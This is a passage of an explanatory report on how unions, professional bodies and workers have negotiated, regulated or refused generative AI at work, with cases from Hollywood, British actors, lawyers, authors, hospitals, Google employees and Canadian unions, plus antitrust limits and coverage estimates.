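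Ross's more practical objection is that schools control AI only on campus. Pupils can still use ChatGPT or Claude on their own phones. Those whose parents can pay for better tools and supervise their use may benefit from a ban, while others use whatever is free without guidance. This is a good argument for teaching older pupils about AI, though a school could do much of that without giving each of them a chatbot.

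The effect of a pause depends on its length and the conditions for ending it. Fairplay's *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* (2026) would last five years, so a pupil entering sixth grade would be starting eleventh when it ended. The MTA would wait until "we fully understand" the risks, a condition that may never be met because the products keep changing. California teachers have proposed conditions that are easier to measure. They want a moratorium until educators have had training and the state has stronger privacy protections, according to CalMatters' *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026).

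The AFT is trying to provide something close to those two conditions through its academy and its company agreements, so a union could reasonably pursue a pause and a deal at the same time. New York comes closest to testing this, because its ban covers one school year and the city will have to decide what to do next while both company agreements are still in force.

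## Refusing AI or setting rules for it without a collective agreement

A lawyer in solo practice, a novelist or a freelance translator has no employer to bargain with, and most software engineers have no union. They can still act together. A professional body can set rules on how its members use AI, and an association can draft contract terms for each member to request. Members of a profession can also jointly refuse to work with AI, although antitrust law restricts such refusals by self-employed people.

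### What the bar requires of lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary association, but most US states base their rules for lawyers on its model rules of conduct. On July 29, 2024, it issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies those rules to generative AI without creating new offenses. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand the tools they use and check the output as closely as the task requires. They must also get a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough.

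Under the opinion, a lawyer who bills by the hour may also charge only for the time the work actually took. If a lawyer who charges $400 an hour used to spend four hours drafting a pleading, and now spends 15 minutes instructing an AI system and 45 minutes checking the draft, the bill falls from $1,600 to $400. The client gets the saving under the bar's rule, whereas a screenwriter who starts from an AI draft still gets the full fee under Article 72.

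Opinion 512 is only advice, and each state decides whether to reprimand, suspend or disbar a lawyer. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* lists California, Florida, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania among the states whose bar regulators had issued their own opinions or guidance. Texas and Oregon published opinions covering much the same duties in February 2025.

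These rules apply to lawyers who use AI, not to the companies that make it. In 2023, two New York lawyers submitted a brief in a case against the airline Avianca that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, and OpenAI was not a party to the case. A bar can't suspend a software company's law license because the company doesn't have one. After the company DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer", the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, made it pay $193,000.

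Still, the bar has more influence over how employers deploy AI than most professional bodies do. Nearly all states prohibit nonlawyers from owning law firms, so the partners who buy an AI system are lawyers too, and the rules make them responsible for supervising its use. A partner who orders junior lawyers to file unchecked AI drafts could face discipline. The confidentiality rule also affects suppliers, since a firm has good reason to avoid a tool that requires every client's consent.

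### Why medical rules reach less far

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the agencies that license US doctors, published guidance on AI in 2024. Under the guidance, doctors who choose to use AI are responsible for how they respond to the AI's recommendations. They should be able to give a reason for following a recommendation, and should record their reason for departing from one. Many doctors work for hospitals or companies that the boards do not license.

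Suppose a hospital sets its sepsis alert to go off too easily, and a doctor harms a patient by following a false alarm. The state board can investigate the doctor, but it usually has no authority over the executives who bought the software and chose the setting. The guidance might encourage doctors to question an alert, but it doesn't give them time to. A contract clause like Montefiore's does more because it restricts what the hospital can require.

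### A contract clause for authors

The Authors Guild, which represents US writers, cannot bargain with publishers on behalf of all its members, so it publishes clauses that authors can ask for individually. The main clause in its *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses* gives the publisher no right to use a book to train generative AI, or to let others do so, unless the contract expressly grants it. The publisher may still use the book with internal AI tools, for example in marketing. The Guild tells authors they will probably have to accept that exception and should keep it narrow.

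Other clauses require the author's consent before a publisher uses AI to narrate an audiobook, translate the book or illustrate it. The publisher also may not make an author write with generative AI, a protection that screenwriters have under Article 72.

The Guild suggests that authors who are willing to sell training rights keep 80 to 90 percent of the income, or $4,000 to $4,500 if a publisher licenses a book for $5,000. But publishers normally count such income against the advance, the money they paid the author up front. If the book still had to earn back $10,000 of its advance, the author would not yet receive any money from the license. The Guild therefore offers optional wording that requires the publisher to pay the author's share within 30 days.

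No one appears to have published a count of how often publishers accept these clauses. The best evidence is in *Some Publishers Begin to Add AI Language to Contracts* (Hershberger, 2024), which reported that Penguin Random House, Hachette and Macmillan, three of the five largest US trade publishers, had wording available that barred them from licensing a book for AI training without the author's permission. In many cases the publisher added this wording only if an author or agent asked, and an author without an agent might not know to ask.

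HarperCollins, another of the five, agreed to license some of its books to an unnamed technology company, with payments of $2,500 per book, according to Fortune's *HarperCollins strikes AI training deal with unnamed company* (2024). It let authors decide whether to take part. A publisher that asks permission gives authors most of what the Guild's clause is meant to secure, though not the share of the money that the Guild prefers.

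Academic authors have done worse. Wiley and Taylor & Francis sold AI companies access to their authors' work without asking them first. Authors Alliance suspects in *Restricting Innovation* (2024) that this was legal, because most academic publishers require authors to sign over extensive rights. In The Bookseller's *Academic publishers and AI*, the UK's Society of Authors found consumer publishers "holding firm", while some academic and educational publishers were licensing older books under contracts that predated generative AI, for tiny payments or none.

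The clause therefore works best for authors whom publishers compete to sign. In *Understanding and applying the Authors Guild recommended AI clauses in publishing contracts*, Bernoff tells authors that terms a publisher calls standard are often negotiable, but warns that they won't get everything they ask for. A young academic who needs a publication to get tenure can't easily walk away over an AI clause.

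A publishing contract also doesn't protect authors from an AI company that takes a book without asking the publisher. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. The authors who sued relied on copyright law, not their publishing contracts.

### The British actors' ballot on digital scans

Equity, the UK performers' union, last negotiated its collective agreements with Pact, the trade body for most UK film and television producers, in 2021, before generative AI became a major issue. The two sides were negotiating replacements when Equity polled its members in December 2025. As The Canary describes it, the question was whether they would refuse to be digitally scanned on set to secure adequate AI protections.

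IBC reports that 75.1 percent of the 7,732 eligible members voted. Everyone eligible had worked under one of the Pact agreements since 2021, according to Screen Daily. InPublishing's *Equity announces indicative ballot results on AI protections for performers* puts the vote in favor at 99.6 percent, which would mean about 23 people voted no.

The ballot was "indicative", so it measured members' opinion but did not authorize any action. Equity would have needed a second, statutory ballot before it could lawfully call on members to refuse scans. Until then, an actor who refused had no legal protection and could have lost the job. UK law at the time required at least half the eligible members to vote in a statutory ballot, and the turnout in the indicative ballot suggested that Equity would easily meet that requirement.

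In June 2026, Equity members approved a separate agreement for programs made for S4C, the Welsh-language broadcaster. It requires producers to get performers' informed consent before digitally recreating or reusing their performances. The Pact talks led to an offer in November. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that producers would have to pay performers for using their replicas and get their permission for each project. Producers also could not use a replica during a strike if that use required consent.

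Equity had asked for informed consent before producers used performances to train AI, but the offer contains no explicit protection against such use. The US commercials contract already requires the actors' union's consent for training. On AI training, it is therefore hard to defend the claim by Equity's leader, Paul Fleming, that the offer has "the best AI provisions in the business" (Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*).

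The ballot probably strengthened Equity's position, but it is hard to say by how much. The reported terms closely resemble those that US studios had accepted a few months earlier, and some of the same companies make films in Britain, so producers might have offered similar terms without any threat. Pact had also called the talks constructive overall when the ballot opened (Rumney, 2025, *Equity Conducting Indicative Ballot of Members Over AI*).

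Voting on the offer closed on November 30. If members accepted it, the agreement will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029. Equity's contracts bind producers, but anyone with a computer can make an AI replica. On the day voting closed, the union published an open letter asking the UK government for "personality rights", which would let anyone object to an unauthorized replica. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) reports that, according to Equity, more than 5,000 members signed.

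### Educators who refuse to use generative AI

Some educators have refused generative AI for themselves, separately from the teachers' campaigns for a moratorium. In *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025), the signers call the technology "corrosive to the agency" of students and educators and object to exploited labor and the copying of creators' work. They promise, among other things, not to rewrite their courses to include it. Furze (2025), in *The Right to Resist*, rejects the criticism that the letter calls for a ban. The letter sets out what the signers themselves will not do and supports students who also want to refuse.

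Dutch academics had asked more of their employers a week earlier. Their *Open Letter* (2025) urged universities to stop adopting AI uncritically and to reconsider direct financial relationships with AI companies. A university could act on the second request without deciding how each lecturer teaches.

Writing Commons' *Why Writing Studies Should Lead—Not Resist—the GenAI Revolution* objects that nearly all students already use these tools, so resistance is "neither realistic nor sustainable". Widespread use is a good reason for a lecturer to redesign take-home essays but a weaker reason to put AI in the curriculum, because students can use a chatbot at home whether or not their lecturer assigns one. But it does show how little pressure the letters can exert, since AI companies can reach the signers' students, and universities can buy the software, without the signers' help.

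Signing a letter gives an educator no new legal rights. A professor who decides how to teach a course can usually leave AI out of it, but a schoolteacher whose district requires an AI tutor may face discipline for refusing to use it, unless a contract or local policy protects that choice.

### Technology workers and military AI

Engineers who build AI can refuse at an earlier stage. In 2018, Google employees learned that their company was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage under a program called Project Maven. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against the work, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

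Google's parent company had around 85,000 employees at the time, so fewer than 5 percent had signed. The signers had influence because AI specialists were scarce and Google was competing to hire them. They kept Google out of the program for a while, but the Pentagon found other suppliers. Palantir became a main contractor for Maven, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on one of Palantir's Maven contracts to about $1.3 billion. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February of that year.

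Later protests at Google were less successful. In April 2024 the company fired about 50 workers after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. US labor law offers little protection for such refusals. It protects employees who act together over their working conditions, but how a customer uses the product may not count as a working condition. It also generally does not protect employees who refuse part of their work while collecting full pay.

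In 2025 about 300 London employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, sought to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had abandoned the weapons pledge. A recognized union could bargain over a right to decline military projects, which staff cannot secure by petition.

In February 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter asking their employers to adopt Anthropic's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Maven had shown that a refusal at one laboratory achieves little if a competitor takes the contract, and the letter was an attempt to solve that problem. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days and said the agreement preserved those limits.

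### When a joint refusal breaks antitrust law

Employees can usually strike together without breaking antitrust law, because Congress has exempted labor unions. Independent professionals are legally businesses, so if they agree on prices or on whom to serve, they may be acting as a cartel.

A good motive does not excuse a profession's agreement to restrict competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics rule that barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition and a profession could not exempt itself. By the same reasoning, an association of freelance translators could not defend a joint boycott by arguing that AI translations are bad for readers.

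The Court left room for ethical rules that help competition work, such as rules against deceiving clients. Opinion 512 seems safe on this ground because it lets lawyers use AI and compete on price.

A 1983 boycott by court-appointed defense lawyers in Washington, D.C., shows how effective an illegal refusal can be. The lawyers earned $30 an hour in court and $20 out of court. About 100 of them handled most of the cases, and around 90 percent of that group stopped accepting new ones. Within about two weeks, the city agreed to pay $35 an hour for all work. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the lawyers had illegally fixed prices. They were free to lobby for higher fees, but the Constitution did not protect a boycott meant to raise their own pay.

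This helps explain why the Authors Guild words its advice carefully. Authors "may request" its clauses, publishers "are free to adopt them", and each author can negotiate the suggested shares of income. If 500 novelists read the advice and each decided on their own to insist on one of the clauses, they would probably be within the law, but if they promised one another that none would sign without it, a publisher could accuse them of an illegal boycott.

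Licensing boards face a related limit when they try to keep out competitors. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against a North Carolina dental board that had ordered people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. The board was not immune from antitrust law because most of its members were practicing dentists and the state had not actively supervised it. A board of practicing therapists that tried to shut out AI counseling services could also lack immunity if the state didn't actively supervise it.

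The line between a worker and a business is not always clear. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that the labor exemption could protect jockeys in Puerto Rico who refused to race over their pay, even though they were independent contractors. The court reasoned that they were selling their labor, not a product. A translator paid by the hour might make the same argument, but a novelist who licenses a finished book would have a harder time making it.

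### More room for freelancers in Europe

The European Commission adopted guidelines in September 2022 that give solo self-employed people more freedom to bargain together. EU competition rules do not apply to collective agreements on the working conditions of self-employed people in a situation comparable to that of employees. That group includes anyone who earns at least half of their annual work income from one client, works side by side with the client's employees, or works through a digital labor platform.

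For example, a translator who earns €22,000 of her €40,000 income from one publisher gets 55 percent from it and meets the test, but a colleague who earns €10,000 from each of four publishers does not. However, the Commission has said it will not act against agreements between freelancers and much stronger clients, such as companies with at least ten staff or more than €2 million in annual turnover. That promise would cover the colleague's agreement with a large publisher, although it doesn't bind national courts.

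The guidelines are more cautious about refusing work. A joint refusal restricts the supply of labor, so the Commission assesses each case separately. If the refusal is necessary and proportionate to reaching a collective agreement, the Commission treats it like the agreement itself. Translators who stopped work until a publisher negotiated over AI would therefore have a better case than translators who simply announced that they would never correct an AI translation.

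### When refusal works

| Who refused | How many took part | Could the other side manage without them? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington defense lawyers, 1983 | About 90 percent of those who regularly did the work | No, few others were ready to take the cases | A raise in two weeks, and a ruling that the boycott was illegal |
| Google employees, 2018 | Under 5 percent signed a petition | Google needed its specialists, but the Pentagon could use other companies | Google left Maven, and the program continued |
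| Equity members, 2025 | About 75 percent of those eligible said they would refuse | Not easily for leading actors, more easily for extras | An offer with terms on consent and pay, but not on training |
| Educators, 2025 | Those who signed open letters | Yes, companies and universities don't need them to distribute AI | No binding rule |

High participation matters most when outsiders could do the work, as singers did during the musicians' recording ban of 1942. If everyone who voted yes in Equity's ballot had refused a scan, about 1,950 eligible members would still have been available, along with performers outside the union. Producers could have filled many crowd scenes from that group, but replacing a lead actor halfway through a film would have meant reshooting that actor's scenes.

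Equity's threat also depended on producers needing actors to cooperate with a scan. A studio may be able to build a replica from footage it already has, a possibility recognized in the US contract's 2026 changes. As that gets easier, refusing scans becomes less effective, so actors have good reason to use the threat to win contract terms that cover replicas however a producer makes them.

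## Judging whether the contracts change what employers deploy

Equity's ballot may have helped win an offer of new terms, but British producers have not yet worked under them. A rule on AI matters as governance only if employers act differently because of it. Judging this requires knowing how many workers have a union contract, how many of those contracts deal with AI, what the contracts require, and whether anyone's behavior changed. Governments count covered workers every year, and researchers have rough figures on the contracts, but the evidence on behavior comes mostly from a handful of cases.

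### How many workers the contracts cover

Unions represented 16.5 million US employees in 2025, or 11.2 percent, including 1.8 million who had not joined a union but worked under a union contract, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute considers the 11.2 percent figure more useful than the membership rate of 10 percent because a contract applies to everyone in the bargaining unit. Union contracts cover about 30 percent of employees in Canada and about half in Germany, where unions often bargain for a whole industry.

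US unions are weakest in some of the office work that generative AI can do most easily. Union members make up only 0.8 percent of workers in finance, 1.2 percent in insurance, and 1.3 percent in professional and technical services. The 600 claims handlers imagined earlier would be very unusual in having a union. Teachers, librarians and other education workers have the highest membership rate of any occupational group, at 32.5 percent.

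### How many contracts deal with AI, and what they require

Kresge (2025), in *Negotiating Tech*, reviewed more than 500 US union contracts for the UC Berkeley Labor Center and published provisions from more than 175 of them. She compiled the inventory to show the range of what unions have negotiated, so that share, about a third, isn't a national rate. The inventory also covers all kinds of workplace technology, much of it unrelated to AI. Kresge told the newsletter Technically that recent contracts increasingly name particular tools, such as generative AI, and often focus on process. Workers want notice, information about how a system works, and a formal role in discussing it.

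The best national figures come from a YouGov survey of 1,634 union members in January and February 2025, reported in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026). Thirty-eight percent said their contract had at least one provision on electronic monitoring or automated tools for tracking workers. The most common provision was a right to notice, which 23 percent reported. Eighteen percent said their employer had to explain how it would use the data, and 12 percent said they could correct it. Most members who reported any provision reported only one or two.

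However, 42 percent of members did not know whether their contract had such a provision. This makes the survey hard to interpret. It also hampers enforcement, since a worker who has never heard of a clause is unlikely to file a grievance under it.

Multiplying these shares by the 16.5 million workers whom unions represent gives a rough estimate of how many Americans have this kind of protection.

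| Assumption | Share of union-represented workers with a provision | Workers | Share of all US employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only a right to notice | 23% | 3.8 million | 2.6% |
| Count any provision that members reported | 38% | 6.3 million | 4.3% |
| Members who were unsure have provisions as often as those who answered | 65.5% | 10.8 million | 7.4% |
| Every member who was unsure has a provision | 80% | 13.2 million | 9.0% |

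The second row is a reasonable central estimate, but the true figure could be half or twice as large. Sampling error adds only about 400,000 workers either way. A larger source of uncertainty is that members may be wrong about their contracts, in either direction. The survey questions covered tracking, not generative AI, so the estimate would not include a clause like the screenwriters' Article 72. No national survey of generative AI clauses appears to exist. Such clauses are probably rarer than tracking clauses, since unions had little reason to write them before 2023.

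Almost nine in ten US employees have no union contract, so they would not be covered even if every contract had a strong AI clause. In an earlier survey of all US workers, conducted in 2024, Hertel-Fernandez found that 69 percent reported some electronic monitoring at work. If both surveys are right, about 16 employees are monitored for each one who reports a contract provision on monitoring. The provisions also aren't concentrated where monitoring is most common. Workers in manufacturing and retail report above-average monitoring, but union members there are among the least likely to report a provision.

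### What employers did differently

Politico gave up two AI products after losing in arbitration, which is the clearest known case of a contract clause changing what an employer deployed. The Sacramento Bee now credits an editor on stories its AI tool rewrites, because its reporters used a contract right to withhold their names. In both cases, a visible change followed a dated complaint. A clause may also deter an employer from buying a tool, but that leaves no change to observe.

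Surveys offer weaker evidence. Hertel-Fernandez found that union members who reported contract provisions on tracking were more likely to say they had meaningful input into technology at work. But a union strong enough to win the provisions might have secured that input anyway, and he does not claim that one caused the other. About a quarter of members understood the tools their employer used but said they had no influence over technology. He also cites research on call centers in which contract provisions changed working conditions. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of generative AI, which would follow similar hospitals or newsrooms, with and without a clause, as their suppliers offered them the same product.

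Hollywood studios have used generative AI since the 2023 strikes. In September 2024 Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a custom model on its film and television library. In July 2025 Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said that generative AI had helped create a shot of a collapsing building for *El Eternauta*, an Argentine series, ten times faster than with ordinary visual effects. But the writers' union reported no sign that the major studios were using AI to generate scripts.

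If Article 72 worked, one would expect this pattern, since it makes AI drafts more expensive to use and does not cover visual effects. But studios might have done the same without it. The minimum fee for an original screenplay is $126,899, while the effects for a large film can cost tens of millions of dollars, so a studio looking for savings would start with the effects.

### Why Hollywood's job losses settle little

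The writers' union counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42 percent fewer than the season before. The drop is weak evidence that the AI clause failed, because writers were on strike for almost five months of 2023 and streaming companies were already cutting back after years of heavy spending. The number of scripted series on US television fell from about 600 in 2022 to 516 in 2023, which would have reduced writing jobs whatever the contract said about AI.

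If the clause saved 100 of those jobs, the fall without it would have been 45 percent instead of 42 percent, a difference too small to separate from the effects of a strike and a slump. The number of writers per episode would be a better measure, since it does not fall just because companies order fewer shows. It would still need adjusting for the minimum staffing rules that the union won in the same strike.

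Actors' employment is also hard to interpret. About 142,000 people worked in the motion picture industry in Los Angeles County at the end of 2022, and about 100,000 two years later. That count includes crews and office staff as well as actors, and some of the work moved to places with lower wages or larger tax credits. The fall began before studios could make a convincing film with AI, so AI can't have caused most of it.

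### Canadian unions that asked and were refused

The clearest formal defeat for an AI clause came in Ontario, where hospital workers cannot legally strike and a board of arbitrators writes the terms when contract talks fail. This process, called interest arbitration, is separate from the hearings that decide whether an employer has broken an existing contract. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) asked a board to make hospitals notify it whenever they anticipated using AI.

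The board refused on August 17, 2026. Its award covers 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The board held that the contract's existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI-related changes. It also thought the notice rule would be too onerous. Hospitals would find it almost impossible to comply because AI is now everywhere in advanced hospital equipment and often belongs to outside companies, according to Torontovka's *Профсоюзы госсектора Онтарио требуют внедрить меры защиты от ИИ на рабочих местах* (2026), a Russian-language report on the ruling.

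The first reason helps the union more than it may seem. If a hospital later introduces an AI system that changes people's jobs and says the old article doesn't apply, the union can quote the board. The second reason is a fair objection to what OPSEU asked for, because a scanner that uses AI to sharpen an image may not affect anyone's working conditions. It is less convincing against a narrower rule. A hospital could reasonably give notice of software that assigns work, scores staff or replaces a task, and it could require suppliers to disclose such features before it buys. The contract expires on March 31, 2027, so the union can soon try again.

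In British Columbia, some employers have refused to discuss AI at all. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) describes talks at the British Columbia Institute of Technology, where a union of 1,800 staff proposed adding AI to the contract's terms on technological change, setting up a joint committee, and requiring disclosure of AI surveillance and human review of AI decisions on hiring and discipline. Chris Hudson, a vice-president at the institute, said the technology was changing too fast for the two sides to agree on wording. The union wasn't persuaded, but AI was not its top priority, so it dropped the proposals and settled in May 2026. The province's teachers asked only for a committee, and their employer would not discuss that either.

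Staff at the University of Toronto did somewhat better. More than 6,100 of them were ready to strike on the day students returned in the fall of 2026, mainly over job security. *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* (Wexler, 2026) reports that their new contract has stronger job protections and a "letter of intent" on AI. The letter recognizes the need to protect employees' data, have people review employment decisions, offer AI training, and monitor how AI affects administrative work. It does not offer outright protection from AI. A member of the union's bargaining team called it a first point on the board, which seems about right.

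These refusals suggest that unions win AI terms when they are willing to delay a settlement to get them. Hertel-Fernandez similarly found that US members whose union had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a provision on tracking, after he controlled for sector, union and the members' characteristics.

### When the employer says it doesn't know

A union that wins a contract clause can still find it hard to use. Montefiore's nurses were due back from their strike on February 14, 2026, with new AI protections. On May 28, the hospital sent layoff letters to the 12 nurses whose work went to Datavant.

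One of the 12 told The Real News Network that she and her colleagues had thought Datavant's tool was there to clear the backlog from the strike. When the number of cases returned to normal, the hospital told them to keep using it, and a few months later they lost their jobs. A notice clause is easiest to enforce when an employer announces a new system as permanent, but this one looked like temporary help when the hospital introduced it.

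Montefiore's executives say they do not know exactly which technology Datavant uses, according to The Rupture Brief. If an arbitrator accepted that as a defense, a hospital could escape an AI clause by not asking its suppliers what they use. A better clause would require the hospital to find out and tell the union, and would treat a supplier's refusal to answer as a reason to assume it uses AI.

The nurses' second grievance avoids the problem. They suspect that managers are now doing work that the contract reserves for union members. To prove that, the union only has to show who is doing the work, whatever software is behind it. This kind of protection, which the Philadelphia carpenters had for fitting doors, may be more useful than the clause the nurses struck for.

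### Which clauses get weaker as AI improves

Many AI clauses are based on the assumption that people do the work better, so they will weaken as models improve. Montefiore's contract bars the hospital from requiring AI that overrides "reasonable" clinical decisions, but if a sepsis model becomes clearly more accurate than most nurses, an arbitrator may find it less reasonable for a nurse to ignore the model. The actors' "significant additional value" test could also shift, since it depends partly on what a synthetic performer can do that a replica cannot.

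Even if a contract still requires a person to review AI output, the review may become a formality. Suppose an editor checks 100 AI summaries a day. If one in 20 contains an error, the editor finds about five a day and has reason to keep looking. If the rate falls to one in 1,000, the editor finds nothing on about nine days out of ten, and may stop reading carefully while the publisher still pays for the check.

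Clauses based on notice, consent or pay still apply when the machine performs well. A studio that uses an actor's replica for the equivalent of three days' work owes three days' pay, whether the result is clumsy or flawless. Better replicas might earn the actor more, because studios would use them more often. These clauses can still go out of date for other reasons.

| What the clause rests on | Effect of better AI | How it can still go out of date |
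|---|---|---|
| AI is inaccurate or inferior | The main reason for the rule gets weaker | An arbitrator defers to the machine |
| Notice of a new system | None directly | Suppliers add AI through constant small updates |
| Consent to a scan or copy | None directly | The employer no longer needs the worker's cooperation |
| Pay for each use | None directly | The employer switches to a product that the fee does not cover |

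Definitions are the weakest part of many clauses. The contract of IATSE Local 891, the film technicians' union in British Columbia, defines machine learning, deep learning and generative AI. It also requires consultation before an employer deploys an AI tool, and protects members from liability if a tool they were told to use violates copyright. Much of the wording comes from 2023 US contracts. Crystal Braunwarth, who represents the union, told Phan Nay that it "holds up, but it definitely needs a revamp". The duty to consult probably holds up best, since it does not depend on how a particular kind of model works.

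Broad wording can last a long time. The Ontario board applied a general article on technological change to AI, although the article did not mention AI. In Hertel-Fernandez's survey, 51 percent of members with contracts from 2021 or earlier reported a provision on tracking, compared with 36 percent of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. Members may misremember older contracts, but the figures are not evidence that a union needs a new clause for each new technology.

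The Hollywood unions have to get this right because their contracts last so long. The actors began bargaining in February 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT's release, and their agreement, like the writers', runs for four years, until 2030. One solution is a reopener, which lets either side renegotiate a single subject before the contract expires. This would also answer Hudson's objection about the pace of change. But a reopener does little for a union that has promised not to strike during the contract, unless an arbitrator can settle the matter.

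### Routes around a contract

An employer can get the benefit of AI without breaking an AI clause. The slowest way is to stop replacing people who leave. Local 34-UNITE HERE, which represents 3,933 clerical and technical workers at Yale, calls this "passive automation" in *Artificial University*. If 8 percent of those workers left each year and Yale replaced only half of them, the unit would lose nearly 600 jobs in four years without a single layoff. A promise of no AI layoffs, like the Washington booksellers', would not prevent this. Talks at the University of Toronto broke down because the university had announced that it would save $20 million partly by not replacing staff who left.

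Outsourcing is faster, as the Montefiore nurses discovered. A company can also move work abroad. The Netflix series with the AI-generated building collapse was made in Argentina, where the Hollywood unions' contracts do not normally apply. Or a company can buy from a new firm that has never had a union. Suppose five people start a firm that makes animated series almost entirely with AI. They have no writers' room, no actors and no union contract. If a streaming service licenses their finished series, it may not have to follow, for that series, the AI terms it agreed to for its own productions.

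Workers also get around the rules. A screenwriter needs the company's consent to write with generative AI, but one who secretly uses a chatbot earns the same fee for less effort. The company may end up with a script it can't fully copyright. The writers' union has little reason to investigate its own members, and detection software is unreliable. The union at Yale reports that AI is officially optional but many members feel constant pressure from managers to use it. AI can spread through an office this way without the formal rollout that would trigger a notice clause.

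### The employers' argument about competition

Employers argue that restricting AI will not save the work, because the work will go to competitors without restrictions. SAG-AFTRA accepted part of this argument in 2023, when it cited non-union competition as a reason not to seek a ban on synthetic performers. A common contract prevents the major studios from undercutting one another on these terms, but it does not bind rivals who haven't signed it.

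The argument is strong when customers can easily switch and the rule prevents a large saving, but it is weak for many of the clauses unions have won. Article 72 adds at most about $103,000, including benefit contributions, to what a studio would pay for rewriting an AI screenplay. That is about 2 percent of the budget of a $5 million film and 0.2 percent for a $50 million film. Few producers would move a film abroad for that, when tax credits and cheaper crews can save them far more.

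A company that replaced most of its cast and crew with AI would be a more serious competitor. But its advantage would come from paying almost no wages, and the unionized studios could match that only by cutting most of their employees as well as dropping their AI clauses.

The risk of losing business to competitors also varies by industry. A port on the East Coast can lose some cargo to other ports, but it can't move its cranes to a non-union country. A hospital has to treat patients where they are, though it can send their paperwork elsewhere. News publishers are more exposed, because readers can get free summaries from a chatbot. An employer that cites this risk in bargaining should be able to name the competitor that would take the work and estimate what the clause would cost. The union can then ask for the records behind those figures and offer a cheaper form of protection if the figures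 are right.

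## Judging whose interests the contracts serve

A rule that changes what an employer does may still help some workers while harming others, or help all of them while harming customers. Only the union's members vote on the rule, but it also affects people outside the union, including readers of AI-written reports, shoppers who ultimately pay the dockworkers' royalties, and applicants for jobs in the same trade.

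### What the ratification votes show

The votes on the Hollywood contracts look like strong endorsements.

| Contract | In favor | Who voted |
|---|---|---|
| Actors, 2023 | 78.33% | 38.15% of eligible members |
| Actors, 2026 | 91.42% | 19.25% of eligible members |
| Writers, 2023 | 99% | 8,525 members |
| Writers, 2026 | 90.38% | 4,738 members |

The actors' approval rate rose by 13 percentage points from 2023 to 2026, but a smaller share of eligible members voted yes. In 2023, 29.9 percent of them did (78.33 percent approval on 38.15 percent turnout). In 2026, 17.6 percent did, based on the figures in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The share voting no also fell, from 8.3 percent to 1.7 percent.

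Among writers, yes votes fell by about half, from 8,435 in 2023 to 4,282 in 2026, while no votes rose from 90 to 456 (WGA, 2026). Michigan Public's *Writers union votes to ratify contract, ending one of Hollywood's longest strikes* (2023) repeated the union's statement that 99 percent "of its members" had voted in favor, but the figure counted only those who voted.

Low turnout doesn't mean that the members who didn't vote objected. The 2023 votes followed long strikes, whereas Dalton reports that in 2026 people widely expected the actors to ratify and a walkout never seemed likely. Some of the non-voters were presumably content, and others may have given up on the union or not acted in years.

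Whether members vote yes also depends on what they think would happen if they rejected the deal. SAG-AFTRA (2023) told them that the 2020 terms would largely stay in force, but without the right to take new claims to arbitration. It also warned that the studios might withdraw some or all of their concessions. An actor who disliked the AI terms therefore had good reason to vote for the deal anyway, much as a day performer may agree to a scan to keep a part.

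Union members vote on a contract as a whole. Suppose 60 of 100 members dislike an AI clause, but 45 of those 60 want the raise more. The contract passes by 85 to 15, even though most members would have rejected the AI clause on its own. Ratification therefore shows that voters preferred the deal to the likely alternative, not that they liked its AI terms. Non-union workers still have less say, since they have no vote on their employer's AI policy.

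### Who gained inside the unions

The actors' 2023 deal served background actors as well as stars. Background actors got an immediate raise of 11 percent, compared with 7 percent for most other performers, and both groups got the same later raises. The union also won more union-covered positions for background actors on the West Coast, which it expected to add 10,700 days of work a year, or about 43 jobs on each of 250 working days.

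But extras got weaker AI terms than other actors, and those terms affect how much the raise is worth. A higher daily rate helps extras only on days when they are hired, and it gives studios more reason to fill crowds with replicas instead.

The 2026 deal widened the divide between high- and low-earning writers. From July 2027, a writer will have to earn $53,773 a year to qualify for the health plan, up from $46,759. Single writers, who had paid no premium, will pay up to $75 a month from January 2027, and those with several dependents will pay up to $200 instead of $50. A cheaper plan with fewer doctors will cost a single writer $25.

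The biggest change affects writers between jobs, who can stay insured by using points they earned in better years once they have at least ten points. The WGA (2026) summary of the deal gives the old and new rules, and the table shows how each set applies to a writer who earns the same amount every year for ten years and stays on the standard plan.

| Yearly earnings | Coverage earned under the old rules | Coverage earned under the 2027 rules |
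|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 1 year | None |
| $130,000 | 2 years | None |
| $210,000 | 2 years | 6 months |

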